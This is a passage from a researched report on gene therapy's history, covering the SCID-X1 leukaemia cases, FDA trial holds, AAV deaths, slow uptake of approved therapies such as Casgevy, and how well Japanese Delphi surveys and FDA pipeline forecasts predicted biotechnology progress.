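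Christof von Kalle, who analysed the children's cells, estimated that only about one insertion in 100,000 would land close enough to LMO2 to activate it. But each child received millions of altered cells. A single dose might have contained 500 to 1,000 cells with such an insertion, according to the Recombinant DNA Advisory Committee's *Minutes of Meeting* (2003), the record of an NIH advisory panel. If one such insertion were enough to cause leukaemia, more of the children should have fallen ill, and sooner. Von Kalle therefore thought something else had to go wrong too.

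More cases followed. *Insulators to Improve the Safety of Retroviral Vectors for HIV Gene Therapy* reports that five of the 20 patients in two SCID-X1 trials developed leukaemia, and one of the five children died. *Current Advances in Retroviral Gene Therapy* reports that the four French cases occurred three to six years after treatment. Basar and colleagues mention a sixth child who became ill about fifteen years later.

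The same type of vector did even more harm in a trial for Wiskott-Aldrich syndrome, another inherited immune disorder. Only one of ten patients had a serious side effect in the first two years, but seven had developed leukaemia by the fifth. A short trial would have made the treatment look much safer than it was.

### The hold of January 2003

The FDA suspended three American SCID trials after the first leukaemia case in the French trial, as California Healthline's *FDA Halts Three Gene Therapy Trials After Patient Develops Cancer* reported in 2002. That October, the FDA's advisers said the trials could restart with new consent forms and closer monitoring. Before the trials restarted, the French team reported a second case. In January 2003 the agency extended the hold to 27 more trials, covering every study that used retroviruses to alter blood stem cells, for any disease.

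The 30 suspended trials were about 15% of the 200 or so gene therapy trials under way in the United States, and half of the trials that used retroviruses. Researchers could not enrol new patients in them, but trials that used other vectors or altered other kinds of cell could continue.

On 28 February an advisory panel voted 19 to 1 to let trials proceed where patients had no acceptable alternative, according to the Tufts Journal's *Gene Therapy*. The FDA eased the restrictions in April, according to *DNA as Therapeutics; an Update* (Saraswat, Soni and colleagues, 2009). The broad hold had lasted about three months. For SCID-X1, the panel wanted trials to wait another 18 months to two years. The FDA suspended three SCID trials again in 2005 after a third French child developed leukaemia. California Healthline's *FDA Advisory Committee Recommends Resumption* reports that the agency's advisers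 then favoured restarting only one of them.

Other countries judged the same evidence differently. In September 2002, German authorities recommended a hold on all trials with retrovirally altered cells. By February 2003 they were willing to let a trial for rheumatoid arthritis continue, but the Paul-Ehrlich-Institut (2003) kept a trial for an inherited immune disease on hold because it altered blood stem cells. British advisers decided it would be unethical to withdraw approval from the UK's SCID-X1 trial, according to Progress Educational Trust's *UK gene therapy report published*. None of the five patients treated by then had shown signs of leukaemia, though a child who joined the trial later developed it.

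### Deaths at high doses of AAV

Many researchers had already turned to AAV, partly because of the inflammation adenovirus caused. One of them recalls in GEN (2011) that attempts to prevent these reactions by redesigning the adenovirus or suppressing the immune system had failed. AAV is milder, but treating muscles throughout the body requires a very large dose, much of which ends up in the liver.

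In 2020 three boys died after developing serious liver disease in a trial for X-linked myotubular myopathy, a severe inherited muscle disease. They had received 300 trillion copies of the vector per kilogram, about 500 times Gelsinger's dose, though the vector was a different virus. The FDA lifted its hold on the trial after about six months, but a fourth boy died in 2021 after a lower dose and the trial stopped again.

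Elevidys had similar problems after it reached the market. Sarepta Therapeutics makes it for Duchenne muscular dystrophy, a fatal muscle-wasting disease, and the FDA first approved it in 2023. In March and June 2025, the company disclosed that two teenage boys who could no longer walk had died of acute liver failure after treatment. In July, it emerged that a 51-year-old man had also died of acute liver failure in a Sarepta trial for another muscular dystrophy, after receiving a different gene in the same AAV vector.

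The FDA put that group of trials on hold and asked Sarepta to stop shipping Elevidys. The company refused at first, then paused shipments on 22 July. Six days later the FDA said shipments could resume for patients who could still walk. In November 2025 it limited the approval to those patients aged four and older, and added a boxed warning, its most prominent type, about liver failure.

### Months of holds and years of delay

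| Event | Harm | FDA action | Length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adenovirus trial for OTC deficiency, 1999 | One death | Hold on one institute's trials | No fixed end |
| First SCID-X1 leukaemia, 2002 | One child ill | Hold on three trials | Still in force in February 2003 |
| Second SCID-X1 leukaemia, 2003 | Second child ill | Hold on 27 more trials | About 3 months |
| High-dose AAV trial, 2020 | Three deaths | Hold on one trial | About 6 months, then a second hold |
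| Elevidys and a related trial, 2025 | Three deaths | Shipments paused, approval narrowed | About a week for patients who could walk |

The last two events came after the first Western approvals, so they cannot have delayed those approvals. The earlier accidents also cannot explain why the first optimistic forecasts failed, because the decade that scientists had allowed in the late 1980s ran out in about 1998, before Gelsinger died in September 1999.

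The accidents could only have delayed approval during the 13 years between Gelsinger's death and the first Western approval in 2012. The 2003 hold lasted three months, about 2% of that period. It covered only about 15% of American trials, so it stopped the equivalent of roughly two weeks of the whole country's trial activity, if every trial counts equally. This rough arithmetic leaves out the longer interruptions to SCID-X1 research. But even a two-year stop to all gene therapy, which never happened, would account for less than a sixth of the 13 years.

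Counting only formal holds understates the disruption, though. The FDA's hold applied only to trials that altered blood stem cells, but the NIH had asked researchers to stop enrolling patients in any retroviral trial that altered blood cells. Carl June of the University of Pennsylvania voluntarily stopped an HIV trial after receiving the NIH's letter. His trial used altered mature T cells, and researchers had followed patients given such cells for hundreds of patient-years without seeing a leukaemia. June later helped to develop Kymriah, which also consists of altered T cells. An ethics board at the National Cancer Institute postponed its review of a similar protocol because of the NIH's request. Steven Rosenberg of the institute complained to the Recombinant DNA Advisory Committee that such boards often treated its advice as binding, even when patients had less than a year to live.

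### How much work did the accidents discourage?

Researchers kept starting gene therapy trials after the accidents, so the field did not come to a halt, but figures from Hanna and colleagues show a long plateau. New trials peaked at 117 in 1999 and did not pass that number until 2008, when there were 120. The number fell between 2009 and 2012, then climbed to 163 in 2015.

Hanna and colleagues attribute the drops to reports of patients being harmed. That is plausible for the years just after 1999, but much less convincing for the dip that began in 2009, six years after the FDA hold and in the middle of a financial crisis. European figures don't follow the accidents closely either. *Clinical development of gene- and cell-based therapies*, which also counts treatments made from unmodified cells, found that trials increased from 2004 to 2010 and then declined. It suggests that changes in European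 regulation caused two of the peaks.

The number of new trials might have kept growing after 1999 if nobody had been hurt, so the field may have lost as much as nine years of growth. Researchers kept running trials throughout that period, though, so they lost less than nine years of work. The number of trials also doesn't measure their quality, and more of the small experiments that the 1995 NIH review had criticized might not have brought approval much closer.

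Patents are a better measure of who lost interest. Kapoor and Klueter (2020), in *Progress and setbacks*, studied about 19,400 gene therapy patent records from companies, universities and public agencies. They compared each organization's patenting in 2003–2005, after the accidents, with its patenting in 1998–2002. The expected number of gene therapy patents fell by 11%.

Patenting fell much more at companies than this average suggests. The study's regression coefficients imply that it fell by about 29% at biotechnology start-ups and 23% at established drug companies, while it rose by about 15% at universities and other public research organizations. Publicly listed firms cut back significantly, but privately financed firms did not. The decline was also steeper in countries where investors could move money easily. The dot-com crash might have caused some of this, but Kapoor and Klueter point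 out that patenting of antibody drugs did not fall at the same time.

An 11% reduction for three years adds up to about four months of lost work at the earlier rate, and the 29% reduction at start-ups adds up to about ten. If the average reduction had lasted from 2003 until 2012, the total would be a little over a year. These estimates are rough and assume that patents track research effort. They may well be too low, because companies pay for most of the large, late trials that lead to approval. When a company leaves, a university can continue the research but often cannot afford a phase 3 trial.

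The evidence on money is also hard to interpret. Goswami and colleagues report a sharp decline in grants but give no figures. *How will the field of gene therapy survive its success?* says that investors lost interest because treatments had failed to materialize and problems had emerged. Large companies had come to see gene therapy as "always five years away, year after year", so some would probably have left even without the accidents. A reasonable guess is that the accidents delayed the field by between several months and a few years. That would be a serious delay, but much shorter than the 14 years by which approval missed the original expectation.

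### The case for immature vectors

The main rival explanation, from Fred Ledley's group at Bentley University, is that companies tried to make products from vectors that scientists did not yet understand well enough. The group sees gene therapy as a series of delivery technologies, each with its own period of development. It found that more than $4.3 billion of investment in gene therapy companies went mostly to early-stage technologies, and that investment fell as those technologies matured. The group suggests that this mismatch may have stalled the field.

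The TIME model (Technology Innovation Maturation Evaluation) measures a technology's maturity from the number of scientific papers published on it. New technologies usually attract few papers at first, then a rapidly growing number, until growth slows. The model fits an S-shaped logistic curve to the logarithm of the cumulative number of papers, log N. A steep, fairly straight stretch on this scale means that the literature is growing exponentially.

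McNamee, Ledley and colleagues mark two points on the curve. The "initiation" point is where growth accelerates most (the second derivative of log N is highest), and the "established" point is where growth slows most (the second derivative is lowest). On a standard logistic curve, these points come about 21% and 79% of the way up.

If a technology begins with 10 papers and will eventually have 10,000, log N (to base 10) rises from 1 to 4. The initiation point comes at about 43 papers and the established point at about 2,300, so this technology counts as established when only 23% of its eventual literature exists.

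According to McNamee and colleagues, early work with the model found that gene therapy, antibody and nucleotide drug programmes begun early in these growth cycles all failed. Successful products entered trials only as their technology approached the established point. McNamee and colleagues' own study of drugs approved between 2010 and 2014 looked at each drug's biological target instead of a delivery method. None of the 102 drugs that fitted the model won approval before research on its target was established. Those that entered trials too early stayed in them three years longer on average. *Modeling timelines for translational science in cancer; the impact of technological maturation* (McNamee and Ledley, 2017) applied the same approach to 138 cancer drugs.

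This explanation fits the early history of gene therapy much better than the accidents do. It accounts for the lack of results in 1995, four years before Gelsinger's death, and for treatments that failed without hurting anyone. By about 2009, for example, researchers had found hundreds of genes that seemed useful against heart and blood vessel disease in laboratory and animal studies. *Development of Viral Vectors for Use in Cardiovascular Gene Therapy* still found no genuine clinical benefit, though people had been talking about gene therapy's "promise" for at least 28 years.

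But the model has serious weaknesses, because it uses publications as a proxy for knowledge. A paper reporting that a vector causes cancer counts towards maturity just as much as one reporting a cure. Researchers may also publish more about a technology because its funding has grown, or less because an accident has frightened their funders. In the second case, the accident would delay the established point, and the model would count that delay as immaturity.

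The established point is also much easier to identify afterwards. In the example above, the point came at about 2,300 papers because the literature would eventually reach 10,000. If the literature were going to reach 100,000, the point would come at about 14,000. Someone who had counted 2,300 papers at the time would not have known which total to expect. The model is therefore more convincing as an explanation of why an old forecast failed than it would have been as a correction when the forecast was made.

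McNamee and colleagues caution that their results do not show that immaturity causes failure. They studied approved drugs, so they do not know how many others failed or why. The finding about investment can also be read differently, because new technologies need money before they are mature, and much of the early spending may have paid for the knowledge that later products used.

### What happened to monoclonal antibodies

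Monoclonal antibodies are laboratory-made proteins that each attach to one chosen target in the body. They attracted great excitement at about the same time as gene therapy and also had serious setbacks. Early versions came from mice, and patients' immune systems often rejected them. According to Kapoor and Klueter, 15 of the 16 major candidates had failed in trials by the start of the 1990s.

Antibodies also had safety problems. European regulators approved Centoxin, an antibody for sepsis, in 1991. The FDA refused to approve it, and it left the European market in 1992 after data showed unexpectedly high mortality in some patients. Organizations then cut their antibody patenting by 24%, a larger fall than in gene therapy patenting a decade later.

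Yet antibodies recovered almost at once. The makers of Centoxin reported good results for another antibody, ReoPro, in 1993 and won approval for it in Europe and the United States the following year. About two decades later, five of the world's ten best-selling drugs were antibodies. If the withdrawal of companies and money were enough to cause a long delay, antibodies should have been delayed longer than gene therapy.

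The most likely reason for the difference is that antibody researchers already had a solution: they knew that mouse proteins provoked the immune system, and they were developing versions with more human material. In 2003, gene therapy researchers could not control where a retrovirus inserted its gene, and the scientists advising the NIH did not know what changes to the virus would help. Antibodies are also easier to manage when something goes wrong, because doctors can stop giving them but cannot easily remove a new gene from a patient's chromosomes.

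Two technologies are a very small sample, and the contrast between them depends partly on how their histories are told. Kapoor, Klueter and Wilson (2017) wrote that antibodies had followed a "smooth trajectory", but three years later Kapoor and Klueter described a distinct period of setbacks for antibodies. Their 2017 co-author was James Wilson, who had directed the Pennsylvania institute.

### How the two explanations fit together

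The immature vectors made the accidents more likely, so the two were not separate causes of the delay. Gelsinger received a very large dose of a virus that reached few of the right cells and provoked a strong immune reaction. The children with SCID-X1 received a vector that inserted its gene at unpredictable places and carried switches that could activate nearby genes.

But not every accident was inevitable, even with immature technology. If the Pennsylvania researchers had stopped after the earlier toxic reactions, as the FDA said they should have, Gelsinger would not have received his dose. The vector would have been just as ineffective, but the field might have avoided its most damaging publicity. The risk of leukaemia evidently depended on the disease and the inserted gene as well as the vector. Strimvelis, the approved treatment for ADA-SCID, uses the same general type of retrovirus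 that caused the leukaemia cases in SCID-X1 patients.

The accidents best explain the timing and pattern of the retreat after 1999, when companies cut back but public laboratories did not. The technology's immaturity better explains why nothing had worked before then and why recovery took so long. Without the accidents, companies would probably have kept more programmes going, and the first Western approval might have come a few years before 2012. But a faster path could have exposed more people to harm. The French children seemed well in spring 2002, but a regulator who approved their treatment then would have learned of the first leukaemia within months.

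Wiskott-Aldrich syndrome shows how much depended on the vector. Seven of the ten patients in the early trial developed leukaemia. In December 2025 the FDA approved Waskyra for the same disease. Like the early therapy, Waskyra adds a working gene to the patient's own blood stem cells, but it uses a newer type of vector designed to be less likely to switch on neighbouring genes.

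## Did approval bring gene therapies into routine use?

A few gene therapies now earn more than $1 billion a year, but several others left the market after treating hardly anyone. Besides an approved product, patients need a hospital that can give it, someone to pay for it and a reason to prefer it to the care they already receive.

### Approved products that found few patients

Glybera, Europe's first approved gene therapy, cost about $1 million per patient. Hilberg and colleagues note that it had only one paying patient. Its maker let the licence lapse in 2017. The approval belatedly fulfilled the late-1980s expectation, but almost nobody outside trials received the treatment.

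Strimvelis did little better at first. Scientific American counted three gene therapy sales in Europe by August 2017, and two were presumably of Strimvelis. Strimvelis treats ADA-SCID, which is so rare that even a successful product would have few customers. It has since passed from GlaxoSmithKline to Orchard Therapeutics and then to Fondazione Telethon, the Italian charity behind Waskyra.

The American company bluebird bio won European approval for Zynteglo in 2019 and for Skysona in 2021. Zynteglo treats beta thalassaemia, an inherited blood disorder, in patients who need regular transfusions, and Skysona treats a rare brain disease in children. In 2021 bluebird announced that it would leave the European Union because governments there refused to make large payments up front. *Clinical hematopoietic stem cell-based gene therapy* (John and Czechowicz, 2025) reports that the company gave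 up both approvals voluntarily. The FDA approved both products in 2022, but that September bluebird's shares were 94% below their 2018 peak, and the company later laid off staff and sought new owners.

Pfizer dropped Beqvez, its treatment for haemophilia B, in 2025, less than a year after the FDA had approved it.

### Casgevy's slow start

Vertex, which makes Casgevy, reports that 64 people received the therapy in 2025, the second full year after approval. Vertex (2026) estimates that more than 60,000 people with severe sickle cell disease or beta thalassaemia are eligible in the countries that have approved Casgevy. About 37,000 of them live in North America and Europe, and the rest in the Middle East.

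The figures for 2026 are higher but harder to interpret. *Vertex Pharmaceuticals Q3 Earnings Call Highlights* (Wilder, 2026) reports about 200 infusions in the third quarter, on revenue of $99 million. That would be about $500,000 per patient, whereas Vertex's 2025 revenue works out at $1.8 million per patient. At the 2025 rate, $99 million would cover only about 55 infusions, so the 200 is probably the total since launch.

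If so, about one eligible person in 300 has received Casgevy, three years after its first approval. More than 750 people, or about one in 80, have started the process.

Forecasts based on these numbers vary widely. At 55 infusions a quarter, it would take about 135 years to treat half of the 60,000. Revenue rose 30% between the second and third quarters, and if infusions grew that fast every quarter, it would take less than five years. But hospitals would by then be treating about 8,000 people a quarter, and nothing in Casgevy's record suggests they could.

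### Products that spread

The most successful products are mainly CAR-T therapies, the class of modified immune cells that includes Kymriah. The 2024 sales below come from Van Arnum (2025) in *Bio/Pharma Industry Radar*. The 2025 sales come from *Q4 2025 Cell and Gene Therapy Sector Data*, published by the Alliance for Regenerative Medicine, an industry body.

| Product | Type and disease | 2024 sales | 2025 sales |
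|---|---|---|---|
| Carvykti | CAR-T, multiple myeloma | $963 million | $1.9 billion |
| Breyanzi | CAR-T, lymphomas | $747 million | $1.3 billion |
| Yescarta | CAR-T, lymphomas | $1.6 billion | $1.1 billion in nine months |
| Zolgensma | AAV, spinal muscular atrophy | $1.2 billion | $1.2 billion |
| Elevidys | AAV, Duchenne muscular dystrophy | $821 million | $899 million |

Kymriah was the first CAR-T therapy on the American market, but it sold $443 million in 2024, less than half as much as Carvykti. Some large companies have abandoned cell therapy. Takeda did so in October 2025 and expected to write off about $394 million.

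High sales can come from few patients. British newspapers reported a price of £1.7 million for Zolgensma in 2020, or about $2.3 million at the time. At that price, annual sales of $1.2 billion represent about 500 patients, or more if health systems negotiated discounts. That may still be a large share of the eligible patients in countries that pay for it, because the disease is rare and Zolgensma is only for children under two. In late 2025 the FDA approved Itvisma, a version for older patients, which doctors give by a different route.

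### Why uptake has varied so much

Price is the most visible obstacle. Skysona cost $3 million when it launched in the United States in 2022, and newspapers soon called Hemgenix, a $3.5 million haemophilia treatment, the world's most expensive drug. Companies say they have to recover research costs from a small number of patients, each of whom buys the product only once. Some supporters add that a single treatment can cost less than decades of conventional care. But an insurer or government has to pay the full price upfront, while any savings come gradually.

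Price explains bluebird's departure from Europe well, but it explains much less of Casgevy's low uptake. According to Vertex, by the end of 2025 insurance or public programmes would cover Casgevy for about 90% of the American patients. Even so, only 64 people worldwide received it that year.

Making a separate batch for each patient takes some of the time. Treatment with Casgevy and similar products starts with drugs that move stem cells from the patient's bone marrow into the blood, where a machine can collect them. A laboratory then selects the stem cells, alters them, usually freezes them and tests the batch before sending it back. In 2025, 147 people had their first cell collection for Casgevy, more than twice the number who received the finished product.

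Before receiving the new stem cells, most patients have chemotherapy to clear the old ones from their marrow. The usual drug, busulfan, can cause infertility. That risk makes gene therapy a hard choice for someone with sickle cell disease who is managing on existing treatment. Vertex is working on a gentler preparation, which it thinks could make more patients eligible.

Only specialized transplant centres can give these treatments, and John and Czechowicz say such constraints have limited uptake. Strimvelis was at first available at only one hospital, in Milan, so most families had to travel abroad for it.

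Nobody yet knows how long most of the benefits will last, because few of the products have been in use for much more than five years. Haemophilia treatments appear to work for at least several years, but their effect is hard to predict. Some children who receive a gene therapy still need substantial care. Uncertainty about the benefits makes the other obstacles worse. The claim that a $3 million treatment saves money rests on the assumptions that patients will need it only once and can then stop conventional treatment. Patients who accept the chemotherapy that some gene therapies require are relying on much the same assumptions.

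CAR-T therapies face several of the same obstacles, usually including made-to-order cells and preparatory treatment, yet Carvykti's sales nearly doubled in a year. The most likely reason is urgency. Someone whose lymphoma has returned after other treatments may have only months to live, while someone with haemophilia can wait to see how earlier patients fare. Elevidys's sales also suggest that urgency matters, since they rose 9% in 2025 despite the deaths and the pause in shipments. But an urgent need isn't enough if no one is willing to pay. Bluebird withdrew Skysona from Europe even though it treats a disease that can kill a child within a few years.

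### Expectations in the press

Hilberg and colleagues studied 176 newspaper articles from 2020 to 2023, the period when bluebird left Europe and prices passed $3 million. They began with 447 search results and removed duplicates and irrelevant pieces. Two of the researchers read all 176 articles twice, looking at the promises in them about safety and effectiveness, profit, and access.

Expectations remained high in articles about effectiveness, access and investment. Journalists tended to present deaths and failed trials as problems that scientists had since overcome. Articles about access were the most critical, with parents describing how they raised money for Zolgensma and doctors questioning whether health systems could afford such treatments. Articles about effectiveness or investment seldom raised these doubts, so their readers might not learn how few people could get a therapy that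 worked.

The study is better evidence of the tone of the coverage than of how much expectations changed. It does not count favourable and unfavourable articles, it deliberately focuses on the critical minority, and it does not analyse a matching set of articles from around 2000. Eight of the articles were actually about other kinds of medicine, four of them about monoclonal antibodies.

We can partly check a forecast in one of the sampled articles. In April 2021, USA Today cited experts who said that gene therapies could be available "within the next few years" for sickle cell disease, Huntington's disease, ALS (a fatal nerve disease), Parkinson's disease and some forms of heart disease. The prediction came true for sickle cell disease in 2023 with Casgevy. In early 2026, ARM published a partial list of products that had reached American regulators or might do so that year. It included a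 gene therapy for Huntington's disease but none for ALS or Parkinson's.

### A treatment made for one child

In 2025 a baby known as KJ became the first patient to receive a gene-editing treatment designed for a single person and delivered inside the body. He had CPS1 deficiency, a rare disorder that, like Jesse Gelsinger's, lets ammonia build up in the blood. A team at the Children's Hospital of Philadelphia developed the treatment and gave it to him within six months of his diagnosis. He took his first steps at the end of the year.

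The six months it took to treat KJ can't be compared directly with the 26 years between the first ADA-SCID trial and Strimvelis, because they cover different stages of development. KJ's doctors went from a diagnosis to a first patient in six months, using editing and delivery methods that researchers had already spent many years developing. The 26 years ran from a first patient to an approved product. KJ's recovery is a proof of concept, and it provides little evidence about how long customised editing will take to become routine.

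A treatment made for one person's mutation can't go through the usual sequence of trials. In late 2025 the FDA's commissioner, Marty Makary, and its head of biologics, Vinay Prasad, outlined a "plausible mechanism pathway" for such cases. Researchers would have to know which genetic fault causes the disease, show that the treatment had corrected it and observe that patients improved. Success in several patients in a row, each given a customised version, could then support approval.

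Soon afterwards, the Philadelphia hospital announced plans for an umbrella trial, which would test versions of KJ's therapy for different rare diseases under one design. In early 2026, ARM was still urging the FDA to support its outline with formal guidance.

Customised editing is also the most extreme case of the made-to-order manufacturing problem. A company that designs a medicine for one child can recover the cost from other patients only if much of the work can be reused in the next version. An umbrella trial could test how much can be reused.

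## How well did expert panels, agencies and models forecast biotechnology?

Some biotechnology forecasts come from a fixed procedure, such as polling hundreds of experts or multiplying the number of products in trials by past success rates. They are a fairer test of forecasting than pioneers' promises because the full set usually survives, including predictions that nobody later quoted. These forecasts were more accurate than those of the late-1980s enthusiasts, but they still tended to put wide use too early and sometimes missed breakthroughs that were very near.

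### How Japan's Delphi surveys work

About every five years since 1971, Japan has asked experts what science and technology will achieve over the next 30 years. It uses a Delphi survey, a repeated questionnaire in which respondents see the group's answers and may revise their own. The National Institute of Science and Technology Policy (NISTEP) has run the surveys since the fifth, in 1992.

Specialist panels write hundreds of short statements, called topics, such as "Development of an HIV vaccine". Respondents rate the importance of each topic and say when they expect it to happen. They then receive the same questions again with a summary of everyone's answers, and some change their answers to be closer to the majority's. The median date from this second round becomes the survey's forecast. For NISTEP's *The 9th Science and Technology Foresight* (2010), panels with 135 members wrote 832 topics,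 and 2,900 experts responded.

The first five surveys contained 4,320 topics in total. Around the end of 2009, expert panels classified each topic as fully realized, partially realized or not realized. *Have Past Foresight exercises been able to correctly indicate future directions?* (Yokoo, 2011) reports that about 70% were at least partially realized. The share that was fully realized was much smaller. The Japanese-language *Study about the realization rate of the Delphi survey* gives the results for each survey after roughly 20 years.

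| Survey | Topics | Year assessed | Fully realized | Partially realized | Not realized |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1971 | 644 | 1989 | 28% | 36% | 36% |
| 1977 | 656 | 1994 | 21% | 63% | 16% |
| 1982 | 800 | 1999 | 20% | 51% | 29% |
| 1987 | 1,071 | 2004 | 16% | 55% | 29% |
| 1992 | 1,149 | 2009 | 10% | 58% | 32% |

Weighting each survey by its number of topics, about 18% of topics were fully realized and 53% were partially realized, so about three quarters of the apparent successes were only partial.

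The fall from 28% to 10% does not necessarily mean the experts got worse. About a quarter of the 1971 topics were predicted for the fairly near future, compared with less than 2% of the 1992 topics. Later surveys also asked more often whether a technology would come into widespread use. Assessors find that hard to judge because it depends on social conditions, so they often rate such topics "partially realized".

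Even the 70% figure is weak evidence that the panels got the timing right, because the assessors did not compare predicted and actual years. They skipped this comparison because they often could not say exactly when a topic had come true. A technology that experts expected in 1985 counts as a success even if it arrived in 2005. The figure also depends on which topics the panels chose, since a panel that wrote only topics that were very likely to come true would get a high score without any forecasting skill.

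There is some evidence that the forecasts were too optimistic on some topics and too pessimistic on others. About 30% of topics had not come true at all, some of them decades after the survey. But assessors looking back after 20 years judged that 20–30% of the topics whose forecast dates were still in the future had already come true at least in part.

The assessors also recorded why topics had failed. In medicine and health care, they cited technical problems for more than 75% of the unrealized topics. Cost was a bigger obstacle in energy, transport and construction. These are the assessors' judgements, but they fit the history of gene therapy before its first approvals, when poor vectors probably caused more of the delay than regulators did.

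### What the surveys predicted for gene therapy

The 1992 survey asked when gene therapy would "become practically applicable to many gene-defect diseases". The median answer was 2016. Assessors marked the topic "partially realized" by the end of 2009, so Yokoo lists it among 13 topics that came true more than five years early.

This was very generous. At the end of 2009, no regulator had approved a gene therapy for an inherited disease, and the products approved in China treated cancer. Gene therapy had helped a few children with inherited immune disorders in trials, but it was hardly in practical use for "many" diseases.

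The same objection applies to most of the other early successes on the list, since the assessors marked all 13 as only partially realized. One is space tourism, which the experts had expected in 2016. By 2009, a few very rich people had paid to visit the International Space Station. Another is a therapy against ageing based on an understanding of how individuals age.

Even a stricter assessor could give the gene therapy forecast some credit. The first Western approval came in 2012, four years before the predicted date, and the first American approvals came in 2017, a year after it. Reaching the forecast's "many" diseases took longer. By the end of 2016, Europe had approved gene therapies for two inherited diseases. By August 2026, the FDA had approved them for about 15, which some people might call many, though there are thousands of single-gene diseases.

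The experts surveyed in 1992 were about right on when approvals would begin, but they expected approvals to cover more diseases sooner than they did. They did much better than the scientists who, a few years earlier, had expected to treat single-gene diseases within a decade. It may have helped that the survey's respondents were anonymous and had less reason than the head of a laboratory or company to promise quick results. But this is a single topic, so luck could also explain why they did better.

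### A date that kept moving

The surveys' forecasts were much worse for preventing metastasis, the spread of cancer to other parts of the body. Where the table gives two dates, two groups of experts assessed the same topic in that survey.

| Survey | Predicted year | Years ahead |
|---|---|---|
| 1977 | 1993 | 16 |
| 1982 | 1999 or 2003 | 17 or 21 |
| 1987 | 2002 or 2005 | 15 or 18 |
| 1992 | 2007 or 2011 | 15 or 19 |
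| 2010 | 2023 for the technique, 2032 for general clinical use | 13 or 22 |

In the 33 years between the 1977 and 2010 surveys, the earliest predicted date moved 30 years later. Each forecast looks reasonable on its own, and someone who read only the latest survey would not know that the earlier dates had passed. A reader who compared all the surveys could have seen the date getting later by almost a year every year. When that happens, experts have not become better at judging how far away the goal is, and the newest date deserves little trust.

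Large companies similarly saw gene therapy as permanently five years away. A date that keeps slipping suggests that nobody yet knows which steps remain, but it doesn't show that the goal is impossible, since gene therapy did eventually arrive.

### The 2019 survey

Recent surveys ask when a technology will be technically achievable somewhere in the world and when people in Japan will be able to use it. NISTEP's *第11回科学技術予測調査 デルファイ調査結果速報* (2019), the preliminary results of the 11th survey, includes 96 topics on health and the life sciences. Around 300 to 360 people answered each of the following questions in the second round.

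| Topic | Technically achievable | In use in Japan |
|---|---|---|
| Genetically modified T cells against solid tumours | 2028 | 2030 |
| Cell or gene therapy for Parkinson's disease, ALS or spinal injury | 2029 | 2032 |
| Genome editing that widely treats single-gene diseases | 2029 | 2033 |
| Cell or gene therapy that restores hearing or sight | 2031 | 2034 |
| Safe gene therapy in the womb for inherited disease | 2032 | 2037 |

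The gaps between the two dates look too short. NISTEP can count a technology as technically achievable once researchers can see in the laboratory how to develop it, which may be before any patient has received it. Yet across all 96 health topics, the longest gap between the two medians is five years. In gene therapy, at least ten years passed between the first lasting benefit and the first Western approval. If these experts are making the usual mistake, it is in how long they expect the step from laboratory to patient to take. The field may now move faster, because researchers can reuse vectors and methods that took decades to develop.

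Assessors will again have to decide what counts as restoring hearing and sight. The FDA had approved Luxturna for an inherited form of blindness before the survey. FDA's *2026 Biological License Application Approvals* lists Otarmeni, a treatment for a rare inherited form of deafness, approved in April 2026. A lenient assessor could say that gene therapy already does both, at least in part, while a strict one would wait for a treatment for the common causes of deafness and blindness.

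### The FDA's forecast for 2025

On 15 January 2019 the FDA's commissioner, Scott Gottlieb, and Peter Marks, who ran its centre for biological products, predicted that by 2025 the agency would be approving 10 to 20 cell and gene therapies a year. They said they based this on the products then in development and on clinical success rates, according to BioSpace's *FDA Develops Guidelines to Handle Expected Influx of Gene and Cell Therapy*. *FDA Announces New Policies to Advance Cell and Gene Therapies* (Werner and Klock, 2019) reports that they also expected the agency to be receiving more than 200 applications a year by 2020 to begin human trials.

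The FDA acted on its forecast. Bloomberg Law's *Gene Therapy Drug Approval to Skyrocket by 2025, FDA Says* (2019) reports that the agency, which had approved only 16 cell and gene therapies by then, was hiring 50 more clinical reviewers to prepare for the increase.

We can check the forecast against FDA's *Approved Cellular and Gene Therapy Products*, which listed 53 products at the end of August 2026. The count below leaves out nine cord blood products, which blood banks supply for transplants. It includes treatments made from unmodified cells or tissue because the forecast covered them. The dates come mainly from FDA's *User Fee Billable Biologic Products and Potencies* (2026) and *2025 Biological License Application Approvals*. We count genetically modified cells as gene therapies, as FDA does.

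| Year | Gene therapies | Other cell and tissue products | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | Zolgensma | None | 1 |
| 2020 | Tecartus | None | 1 |
| 2021 | Abecma, Breyanzi | Rethymic, Stratagraft | 4 |
| 2022 | Adstiladrin, Carvykti, Hemgenix, Skysona, Zynteglo | None | 5 |
| 2023 | Casgevy, Elevidys, Lyfgenia, Roctavian, Vyjuvek | Lantidra, Omisirge | 7 |
| 2024 | Aucatzyl, Beqvez, Kebilidi, Lenmeldy, Tecelra | Amtagvi, Ryoncil, Symvess | 8 |
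| 2025 | Encelto, Itvisma, Papzimeos, Waskyra, Zevaskyn | None | 5 |
| 2026, to August | Genglycos, Kresladi, Otarmeni, Tudriqev | Tregzi | 5 |

The FDA approved five products in 2025, half the lowest number it had predicted. ARM, the industry body, counts six but does not name them. The sixth may be Avance, a processed nerve graft that the FDA licensed that December but leaves off its list of cell and gene therapies. Someone counting only new treatments might count four, because Itvisma is a version of Zolgensma.

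No other year reached ten approvals either. The closest was 2024, with eight, or nine if you count a cord blood product. In 2026 the agency had approved five by the end of August, and it licensed Voceryq, a treatment made of DNA, on 30 October.

The forecast was right that approvals would rise. They went from one in 2019 to eight in 2024, so a forecast of no growth would have been less accurate. But gene therapy approvals stopped growing early. The FDA approved five in each year from 2022 to 2025, and all of the increase after 2022 came from other cell and tissue products.

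### How pipeline models work

The FDA's method is a simple pipeline model. The forecaster counts the products in each trial phase and multiplies each count by the chance that a product will pass all the remaining phases. The example below uses invented counts and the FDA's general success rates for drugs, taking the midpoint, 27.5%, for phase 3.

| Current phase | Products | Chance of passing all remaining phases | Expected successes |
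|---|---|---|---|
| Phase 1 | 100 | 0.70 × 0.33 × 0.275 = 6.4% | 6.4 |
| Phase 2 | 60 | 0.33 × 0.275 = 9.1% | 5.4 |
| Phase 3 | 20 | 27.5% | 5.5 |
| Total | 180 | | 17.3 |

The forecaster also needs to estimate how long each phase takes. Products already in phase 3 may reach the market within a few years, while those in phase 1 may need most of a decade. A model that misjudges these times can predict the right number of products but get the year wrong.

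Small errors in the success rates compound. If every rate is a tenth lower than the forecaster believes, about 27% fewer of the phase 1 products will succeed than forecast. Even if the rates were exactly right and each of the 180 products succeeded or failed independently, the total number of successes would usually fall between about 10 and 25. The real range is wider because gene therapies share vectors, so a safety problem with one therapy can stop several others.

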